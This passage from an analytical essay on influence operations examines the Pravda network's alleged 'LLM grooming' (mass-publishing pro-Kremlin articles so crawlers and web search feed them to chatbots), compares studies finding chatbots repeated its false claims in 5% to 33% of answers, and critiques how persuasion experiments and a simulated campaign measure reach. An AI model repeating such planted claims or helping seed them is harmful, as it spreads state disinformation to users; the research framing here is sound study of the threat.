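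The objection does not apply to every operation. The Kenyan operator's tweets and the comments in "Bogus Bylines" imitated public opinion, and such imitation fails if the public never sees it.

### The Pravda network

Influence operations may also try to reach people through chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet its English-language site had only about a thousand visitors a month. Some researchers suspect that its operators are publishing for AI companies' web crawlers, hoping that models will learn the claims or find them through web search. These researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming".

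NewsGuard, the company that tested chatbots on the Talarico accusation, reported in March 2025 that it had asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. But NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request for help spreading it. Most people's questions are presumably closer to the neutral kind.

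*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower figures. The four chatbots tested repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. The Pravda references tended to appear when few reliable outlets had covered the topic. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were drawing on whatever they could find, which can happen without the network manipulating them.

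Both explanations predict that chatbots will sometimes cite Pravda sites, but they differ on whether publishing more would help the operators. If a lack of good sources is the cause, publishing many articles on a well-reported subject should achieve very little, while a single page on a neglected one may be enough. The Talarico case fits this explanation because the chatbots repeated the accusation within a day, before reliable sources had rebutted it. Researchers could test the idea by comparing chatbots' answers on pairs of equally obscure claims, where the network has published only one claim in each pair.

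For now, few people see such answers. A chatbot that repeats a claim in 5% of its answers misleads only some of the people who ask about it, and most people will never ask.

Each of these harms needs its own measure.

| Harm | What to count | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Whether targets post less or give up | The operators' claims, though three of the targets were still active on X in late 2025 |
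| Polluted search results | How many of the first results are fake | Impostors ranked above the dissident Hui Bo's real account on X |
| Recruitment | Replies, and what the targets gave away | None for "VAGue Focus" |
| Chatbot answers | The share that repeat a false claim | 5% to 33%, depending heavily on the questions |

### Experiments that supply the readers

Persuasion experiments guarantee exposure, so they measure how writers differ in persuasiveness but not how accounts differ in reach. In Goldstein and colleagues' survey, human propaganda was about 1.2 times as persuasive as GPT-3's, whereas the "Fish Food" tweet from the large account got about 2,600 times as many views as the one from the small account. Even if 99% of the large account's views were fake or inattentive, it would still have about 26 times as many real views as the small account.

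Such experiments also leave out editors, whom polished English seems to have helped persuade in "Bogus Bylines" before any reader saw the articles. Researchers could test this by showing consenting editors a mix of pitches from genuine freelancers and from non-native writers, some of the latter polished by a model, and asking which they would accept. Half the editors could also receive a short guide to checking a contributor's identity. If the guide stopped most of the fake contributors, better writing would matter much less than Linvill suggests.

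Anthropic's simulated campaign leaves out the same step because it takes place entirely on social media. Claude Mythos 5.1 could therefore score close to the maximum without getting anything into a newspaper. In 2026, none of the operations that relied only on social media accounts got past Category Three.
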